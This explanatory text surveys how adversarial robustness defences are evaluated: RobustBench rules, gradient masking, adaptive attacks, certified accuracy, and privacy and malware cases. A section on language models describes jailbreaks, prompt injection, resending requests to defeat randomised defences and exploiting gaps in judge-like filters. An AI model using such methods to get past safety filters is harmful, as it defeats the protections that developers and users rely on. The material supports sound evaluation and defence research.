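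*A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023), a student project, has a table showing which of four norms each of 35 papers used. The table has no perturbation budgets or accuracy figures, so it can't be used to rank anything. But a reader can use it to find earlier work on L2 attacks, then take the scores from those papers and from later attempts to break the defences.

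## What does a fair comparison contain?

A fair comparison tests every defence on the same images and with the same perturbation budget, using attacks that suit each defence. The RobustBench leaderboard, which sets the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, meets the first two conditions. Its organisers try to meet the third by restricting which defences may enter.

### How RobustBench works

Croce and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the model and fix one budget for each combination of dataset and norm. To save time, they test ImageNet models on a fixed sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. To enter a model, a team must have a public paper and share the model's weights, either publicly or privately with the organisers. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They sometimes list a model before they have its weights, but mark the score as unverified.

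Every entry also has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients must generally not be zero. Otherwise the evaluator needs gradient-free attacks, which tend to be weaker, or BPDA, which is hard to standardise.
- It must not use randomness. Averaging gradients with EOT is not always enough, and randomness changes the definition of robust accuracy.
- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Gradients through such a loop are difficult or very expensive to compute, and attacks on these defences usually need hand-made losses.

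Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of models that follow the rules, so the leaderboard has a second column for the "best known" accuracy, the lowest that any evaluation has found. Anyone may submit a stronger attack. The AutoAttack software also prints a warning if Square, its gradient-free attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The k-winners-take-all defence triggered this warning, and its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the organisers ran Square from 30 starting points instead of one.

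### The leading scores

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* found that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The table shows the leader on each track by best known accuracy, next to a rival called MeanSparse:

| Track | Leader, best known | Year of leader | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 2024 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
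| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 2023 | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 42.66% | 2023 | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 59.68% | 2023 | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and removes small variations in its internal features. It comes first on all four tracks under AutoAttack, so *VanillaBench*, which uses that column, ranks it as the most robust. In the best known column, it loses the lead on every track. RobustBench attributes the lower CIFAR-10 score to attacks with BPDA, which suggests that MeanSparse had masked the network's gradients. The same network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so MeanSparse appears to have added no robustness. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where the plain network scores 42.66%.

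The software gave no warning of this because its check only compares AutoAttack's own attacks with one another. Readers should rank models by the "best known" column and give little weight to small gaps. On ImageNet, the leader is 0.12 points ahead of the next model, which is six images out of 5,000.

### What the rules mean for preprocessing and detection

Most of the preprocessing defences discussed so far break at least one rule. Reducing the number of colours gives zero gradients, random resizing and DiffPure use randomness, and Defense-GAN searches for a matching image before it classifies. A preprocessor that is deterministic and differentiable could enter, but few of the best-known ones are both.

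Detectors do not fit the leaderboard's format either. It accepts classifiers that always choose a class, and it has no column for wrongly rejected images.

Designers of these defences often run AutoAttack themselves and report the result beside scores from RobustBench. Both figures come from AutoAttack, but RobustBench's organisers chose it for models that obey their rules. They have added warnings to AutoAttack that appear when a model breaks those rules.

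### What robust models give up

RobustBench lists each robust model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would achieve. *VanillaBench* adds this comparison for 186 models. It uses several reference points, including the best ordinary model ever published for the dataset and an ordinary model with the same architecture. The gaps below are averages in percentage points:

| Track | Models | Clean accuracy | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the same or a similar architecture | Behind exactly the same architecture |
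|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap in clean accuracy to the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because that model may also have a better architecture or more training data. Comparing with an ordinary model of the same architecture isolates the loss better, but about half of the architecture matches are only approximate, and the exact matches cover fewer models. The averages also include many older defences. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the L-infinity norm are 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model.

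The earlier break-even calculation for Mądry and colleagues' network also works for newer models. Against an ordinary network that fails on every attacked input, a robust network with clean accuracy g points lower and robust accuracy r makes fewer errors overall once the share of attacked inputs exceeds

g / (g + r)

One leading CIFAR-10 network from 2023 has 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy. It matches the overall accuracy of an ordinary network of similar architecture (95.34% clean accuracy) when about 3% of inputs are attacks, and that of the best ordinary model (99.5%) when about 8% are. The second figure is the relevant one for a buyer who could use either ordinary model.

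### Architecture, training and extra data

A defence can rank higher on a leaderboard because it uses a larger network or more training data, rather than a better training method. One 2021 method appears on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard with three networks, each trained with the same 100 million generated images. Its robust accuracy is 58.50% with the smallest network, 63.38% with a larger one and 66.10% with the largest, so network size alone makes a difference of up to 7.6 points. Another method scored 65.87% with extra training images and 57.14% without them on the same architecture, a difference of 8.7 points.

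The leaderboard's column for extra data leaves out generated images. The leading CIFAR-10 model used 300 million of them, which readers learn only from a note under its title.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, removed these differences for more than twenty training methods. Most of the methods are cheaper versions of adversarial training that create each training example with a single gradient step. Pan and Yao rewrote all of them in one codebase and used one architecture per dataset, 100 passes through the training data and no extra images. They trained each model three times. These are some of their CIFAR-10 averages:

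| Training method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD and weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 seconds |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 2,937 seconds |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 seconds |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 53.12% | 48.64% | 1,824 seconds |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 46.31% | 44.33% | 6,954 seconds |
| ELLE | 47.19% | 32.46% | 2,943 seconds |

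Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the average as the final network. NuAT beats plain adversarial training by 5.8 points under AutoAttack but is 0.4 points behind adversarial training with weight averaging. A paper that used weight averaging only with its own method could therefore report a large improvement that came mostly from the averaging.

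The ranking of defences also depends on the attack. LIET ranks first under PGD but third under AutoAttack. ELLE's AutoAttack score had a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, so reporting a single lucky run would have greatly overstated its average. NuAT ranked second on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, well below plain adversarial training at 21.44%.

The benchmark has weaknesses. Identical settings can suit some methods better than others, and Pan and Yao helped design several of the methods they compare, including LIET. They also state that every method used weight averaging, but they list adversarial training both with and without it.

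### A format for comparing defences

The following format covers defences that RobustBench leaves out. Each column answers a problem that has already made published comparisons misleading:

| Column | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Dataset and number of test images | Scores on different datasets are not comparable, and the number of images determines the margin of error. |
| Norm and budget | A score at another budget is a different claim. |
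| Attacker's knowledge and number of tries | A random defence may survive one try and fail within ten. |
| Clean accuracy | It shows what the defence costs when nobody attacks. |
| Claimed accuracy | The drop from this figure to the next one shows how much the designers' own test missed. |
| Best adaptive result, with source and date | This is the lowest upper bound. The source shows whether an outsider has tested the defence, and the date shows how recent the test is. |
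| Same network with adversarial training alone | It shows what the defence adds to the usual baseline. |
| False-positive rate | A detector can raise its score by rejecting ordinary inputs. |
| Inference cost | The defender could spend the same computing time on a larger network. |
| Certified accuracy | It is a lower bound, so it does not belong in a column of upper bounds. |
| Code and weights | A high score means little if outsiders cannot attack the model. |

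Readers should sort the table by each defence's accuracy under the strongest adaptive attack. This order is provisional, because a better attack may lower one defence's accuracy more than another's. The order of two defences is certain only when one's certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack.

A fair comparison reports certified accuracy, where it exists, alongside accuracy under attack, so that readers can tell a settled result from a provisional one. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a small network trained for certification has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, but it provably classifies 32.24% of the test images correctly under any perturbation within the budget, and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%. An adversarially trained network from 2019 has 92.80% clean accuracy and 29.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. The certified network is therefore more robust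 at this budget. No future attack can change that, because a stronger attack could only lower the 29.35% and could not push the certified network below 32.24%.

### The format applied to five defences

The next table has one defence per column. It includes the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the strongest MeanSparse model and the certified network just described. DiffPure represents purification, and the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far represents detection. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Cells marked "unknown" still need to be filled from the original paper or by a new measurement.

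| | Adversarial training | MeanSparse | DiffPure | Verifier | Certified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | unknown | unknown | 10,000 |
| Attacker's knowledge | full | full | full, except the random numbers | full | full |
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 93.60% | unknown | 93% before rejections | 44.73% |
| Claimed accuracy | 45.8% | 75.28% | 70.64% | unknown | unknown |
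| Best adaptive result | 44.04% (Croce and Hein, 2020) | 73.10% (RobustBench, date unknown) | One try: 46.84% (Lee and Kim, 2023). Several tries: under 17.19% (Kassis and colleagues, 2024) | at most about 42%, with rejection (from its designers' attacks, 2026) | 32.64% (RobustBench, date unknown) |
| Adversarial training alone | the baseline itself | 73.71% | 63.38%, same type of classifier | unknown | unknown |
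| False positives | never rejects | never rejects | never rejects | 5.55% | never rejects |
| Inference cost | one network | unknown | about 100 denoising steps, then the classifier | two networks | one small network |
| Certified accuracy | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | 32.24% |
| Code and weights | public | public | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Adversarial training, MeanSparse and the certified network can be compared directly as finished systems. MeanSparse is far ahead, but its underlying network is newer and used generated training images. Its lead over Mądry and colleagues' network therefore does not show that its method is better, and the figure for adversarial training alone suggests the opposite.

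Readers can compare DiffPure with those three once they have decided how many tries the attacker gets. DiffPure is slightly ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network when the attacker gets one try, but falls below even the certified network when the attacker gets several. Repeated tries do not help against the certified network, because it always gives the same answer to the same image. Apart from sampling error, a later attack can only widen the gap between DiffPure and the certified network.

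Comparing the verifier with the three classifiers is fair only if the application allows the verifier to reject inputs. Its figure is more likely than theirs to fall under further attacks, because it comes only from attacks by the verifier's designers. Comparing the verifier with DiffPure also requires fixing how many tries the attacker gets and how rejected inputs are counted.

### Who should pay for the tests

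Standard tests take little compute for models that follow RobustBench's rules. Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on four models with a single Tesla V100 graphics processor. Run times ranged from 1.6 hours for a small ImageNet network to 15.1 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Across four runs with different random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.02 points. Weak models take less time to test because AutoAttack skips images the model has already misclassified.

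A purifier takes far longer to test. Suppose an attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network takes 11.8 hours, as it did for one model in that study. If a purifier makes each gradient take 100 times as long to compute and the attack averages over 20 random draws, the same attack takes 23,600 hours, or about 2.7 years, on one processor. With 512 test images instead of 10,000, it takes about seven weeks.

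An evaluator who cannot run the full test should reduce the number of images before reducing the number of attack steps, because a smaller sample makes the score less precise but does not favour the defence.

A defence's designers should provide the first adaptive attack, the baseline and working code, because they know the defence best and every outsider would otherwise have to repeat the work. But designers benefit if their attack fails, so someone else has to check it. RobustML, an earlier website, relied entirely on volunteers to test the claims it collected, and Croce and colleagues found that they did so too rarely. Conferences that publish robustness claims could pay for some of these checks, since a failed defence also wastes later researchers' time.

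### Do strict rules shut out new ideas?

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could discourage research on the defences they exclude. They accept that randomness can improve robustness, and randomised smoothing gives certificates. They still consider the rules unavoidable, because a leaderboard with unreliable scores would not show which ideas work, and they promise to relax the rules when reliable standard tests exist.

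Their argument justifies leaving a defence off a leaderboard that uses one standard attack, but it does not show that the defence is weak. A researcher with a promising randomised defence still needs somewhere to compare it with others.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) presents a defence that is hard to evaluate. It classifies an image by its distance, inside the network, from a typical example of each class. These examples depend partly on the other images in the batch and the network's provisional labels for them. A tiny change to the input can flip a label and abruptly shift the typical examples, so ordinary gradient-based attacks fail. Wang warns that a naive test would make the defence look stronger than it is, and proposes running AutoAttack on several substitute models, including the original classifier.

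A table with the columns proposed here could include Wang's defence without treating its score as equal to one that outsiders have tested. The source column would show that the designer also wrote the test. The attacker's knowledge column would have to record whether the attacker controls the other images in the batch, since those images can change the model's answer.

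## Do the same evaluation errors appear outside image classification?

The same errors appear in evaluations of language-model defences, where some are harder to avoid. In a *jailbreak*, an attacker words a request so that a language model produces content its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker places instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Rando and colleagues, in a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argue that robustness to such attacks is harder to define, achieve and evaluate than robustness to small changes in an image. Published language-model defences have scored far worse under adaptive testing than in their original evaluations.

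### What changes with language models

A norm budget makes sense for images because the correct label depends on the image. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label, so the altered picture has to stay close to the original. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, and the developer wants the model to withhold bomb-making instructions however the request is written, so researchers almost always let the attacker send any text. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless with an image classifier because anyone who can retrain it can ruin its accuracy.

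Without a perturbation budget, evaluators lose a useful check on their attacks. An attacker who can change an image without limit must be able to fool the classifier, so if the attack fails, something is wrong with it. A language model could in principle refuse every harmful request, so a failed attack on it might mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak.

Weak attacks are also more likely with text, because it consists of separate symbols that an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount, which makes gradients less useful. Rando and colleagues say that people still find stronger attacks than programs do. This may soon change, since the agents in *Claudini* designed better attack algorithms than the existing ones. However, *Claudini* compared those algorithms only with other programs.

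Usefulness is also harder to measure. For a classifier, it can be measured as accuracy on clean inputs, but people use language models for many different tasks. It still has to be measured, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Finally, companies often update their models without announcing it, so a defence tested in March and a rival tested in June may have been tested on different models with the same name.

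### Familiar defences in a new setting

Most language-model defences have a counterpart among image defences:

| Image defence | Language-model counterpart | Main risk in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Training on known attacks, or on disturbances to the model's internal values | The test uses the same kinds of attack as the training |
| Random preprocessing | Random changes to the prompt | The test allows only one try |
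| Detector | A filter that blocks suspicious prompts or answers | The test ignores harmless requests that the filter blocks |
| Certified defence | No general equivalent | There is no lower bound to set against the attack results |

An attacker can resend a request until it gets past a randomised defence, which is the same weakness that randomised purifiers have. Filters, like image detectors, can raise false alarms, but here a false alarm means refusing a legitimate request.

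### When another model decides what counts as success

An image attack succeeds if the predicted label is wrong, which a program can check exactly. Whether a language model's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive. Researchers therefore usually use another language model, called the *judge*, to classify the answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models and used one judge to select the answers that looked harmful. People then rated each selected answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or above counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the answers, or 22%, were harmful.

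Four other judges then rated a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many did little better. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, had an accuracy on answers to unmodified harmful requests that ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model wrote them. Agreement between judges did not help much, because on some topics nearly all of them gave the same wrong rating.

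These figures exaggerate how unreliable judges are in ordinary use. One judge had already labelled every answer in the study a successful attack, rightly or wrongly, so the sample left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a small study without this selection step, the HarmBench judge matched human judgements on 82% of one set of answers and 90% of another. The lowest agreement among the study's four judges was 69% on the first set and 75% on the second.

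If an evaluation samples many answers per request and counts the request as broken when a judge flags any of them, even a fairly accurate judge can greatly inflate the attack success rate. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. With 100 answers per request and independent errors, the measured attack success rate would be about 87%, although the true rate is zero.

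*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack with the highest reported success rate to last place. The study tested no defences, but a defence could make the problem worse by changing how a model writes.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) gave the same stored answers to four judges. All four agreed on which of two conditions had the lower attack success rate, but their rates differed by a factor of two to four. They disagreed about answers that outlined something harmful but left out the harmful part. Two defences scored by different judges therefore can't be compared, just as two image defences tested with different budgets can't.

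Such mismatches are easy to produce. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for this research, collects 13 judges from earlier work and warns users when their settings differ from the established ones. The paper also reports bugs, inconsistent threat models and undisclosed judging criteria in existing code. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) examines six common evaluation methods and reports that no earlier study had compared them on the same human-labelled data.

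### A filter that resembles the judge

Using the same judge for every defence removes differences in strictness, but it unfairly favours any defence whose filter works like that judge. Rando and colleagues warn that such a defence can score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks the judge fails to detect.

Suppose 100 attacks produce harmful answers, and the judge recognises 70 of them. Defence A filters answers with a copy of the judge. Defence B has a different filter that blocks 80 of the 100, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's:

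| | Harmful answers that get through | Attack successes the judge counts |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 30 | 0 |
| Defence B | 20 | 14 |

Defence A gets a perfect score even though it lets through 50% more harmful answers than B, because the judge misses exactly the answers that A's filter misses. An attacker who learns what the filter misses could also produce more of these answers. The evaluator needs a judge built differently from the filter, and people to check some of the answers that both the judge and the filter accepted.

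### Has there been no progress?

Rando and colleagues claim in their paper's title that the field is not making any progress, but in the abstract they say more cautiously that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. They also discuss four opposing views.

Some researchers see the new difficulties as a sign that the field has matured. They argue that small changes to images were always a simplified problem, and that the field could have invented similar limits for text, such as a fixed-length addition to a prompt, but chose to study realistic attackers instead. Rando and colleagues accept that this work has value, especially when it demonstrates a clear and immediate danger. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, formal problems on which researchers can measure whether a method works.

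Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while an image classifier must resist attacks and still recognise cats. Some defences therefore look for signs of forbidden content in the model's internal values. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, so it is hard to define what a model must never output, or to test that it never does. They add that detectors based on internal values failed for images, and that researchers have already found weaknesses in the language-model versions.

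A more practical view is that companies can make failures rare enough by combining several imperfect safeguards. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they object that outsiders can't properly test complex, secret systems. A safeguard may therefore reduce harm even if nobody knows its worst-case strength, just as a query limit can deter some attackers without making an image classifier more robust.

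The remaining objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that worst-case robustness has barely improved and that most models still fail under some attack. Their evidence is stronger for the claim that researchers measure progress poorly than for the claim that there has been no progress, because a bad test can miss a real improvement as well as show a false one.

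### Privacy defences and a fixed attack

The same errors appear in research on privacy. In a *model inversion* attack, someone with a face-recognition model's weights tries to reconstruct recognisable pictures of the people in its training data. The attacker adjusts an image generator's input until the model identifies the generated face as the target person. The share of reconstructions that show the right person is a lower bound on what the model leaks, because a better attack might recover more.

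Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, asked whether published defences had withstood only one version of the attack. They note that recent papers often used a standard attack with its published loss and settings, even against defences that change the gradients the attack relies on.

They tested 13 ways of training a model, including eight practical privacy defences, on two sets of celebrity photographs and two network architectures. They kept each trained model and the image generator fixed. Their two adapted attacks replaced the loss with a form of cross-entropy and made the initial step size ten times larger. These are the results for one architecture on FaceScrub, a dataset of 530 people:

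| Defence | Clean accuracy | Leakage, standard attack | Leakage, best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |

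NegLS makes the model overconfident, which disturbs the attack's gradients. Under the standard attack, it ranked first among the eight defences and seemed to leak about a quarter as much as MID. It falls to fifth under the best attack and leaks more than MID, and its clean accuracy is also lower than MID's. All eight defences still leak less than the undefended model.

NegLS's designers had tested it with other losses and other step sizes but, according to Smith and colleagues, missed the weakness because they never combined cross-entropy with a larger step size. Trying several changes one at a time can therefore look thorough and still miss an effective attack.

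On the other dataset, CelebA, the adapted attacks raised NegLS's leakage only from 34.0% to 35.9%. The same changes were less effective overall when applied to a second published attack, although they again revealed much more leakage from NegLS. Results tables also need to include clean accuracy. On CelebA, RoLSS-SSF leaked only 4.5%, but its clean accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 84.5% for the undefended model.

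This field has a judge problem as well. A separate neural network decides whether each reconstruction shows the right person. Smith and colleagues gave the same FaceScrub reconstructions to the usual network and to an adversarially trained version of it:

| Attacked model | Leakage, usual evaluator | Leakage, adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

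Adversarial training roughly halves the leakage as measured by the first evaluator, but roughly doubles it as measured by the second. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator's result as the truth, and they measure leakage only with neural networks. Asking people to identify a sample of the faces would help settle which evaluator is more accurate.

The answer matters for adversarial training because Smith and colleagues found that more robust models generally leak more. They fitted this relationship on 16 models and used it to predict leakage in 32 others. The fit (pseudo-R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.60 with the standard attack and usual evaluator, 0.66 with the adapted attacks, and 0.74 when they also changed the evaluator. The last improvement is weaker evidence, because an adversarially trained evaluator may be biased towards faces from adversarially trained models.

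### Malware detectors and the wrong attack

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied detectors that operators update as malware changes. Adversarial training with either PGD or a malware attack called MalGuise protected the detectors against the attack used in training. However, training against MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise. Increasing the PGD training budget from 2/255 to 8/255 did not reliably help either. Testing each detector only against the attack used to train it would have made both kinds of training look successful.

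### Which rules carry over

Evaluators still have to specify the threat model before testing, but a language model's threat model needs different details. It should state whether the attacker can only send prompts or also has the weights, whether the attacker may retrain the model, how many tries the attacker gets, and which outputs count as harmful. For a closed system, it should also give the version and the date.

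Adaptive testing applies unchanged outside image classification, as the privacy results show. So does reporting how much a defence degrades the model for ordinary users. For a language model, this means reporting the share of legitimate requests it refuses and its performance on ordinary tasks, with and without the defence.

Norm budgets do not carry over to most attacks on language models. Limits on access, attempts and computing time can make two tests comparable, but they do not define a set of similar inputs as a norm budget does. Researchers can still set an artificial limit on the text for a scientific study, as long as nobody mistakes the result for protection against unrestricted attackers.

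A single automatic score is safe only when a program can check the outcome, as in some prompt-injection tests that record whether the model sent an email it should not have sent. When a judge scores the answers instead, the evaluator should have people check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged answers. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 answers, and people find that 60% of the flagged sample and 5% of the unflagged sample are harmful. An estimated 120 of the flagged answers and 40 of the unflagged ones are then harmful, which is 16% of the total. Using the judge's flags alone would give 20%, and correcting only for false alarms would give 12%.
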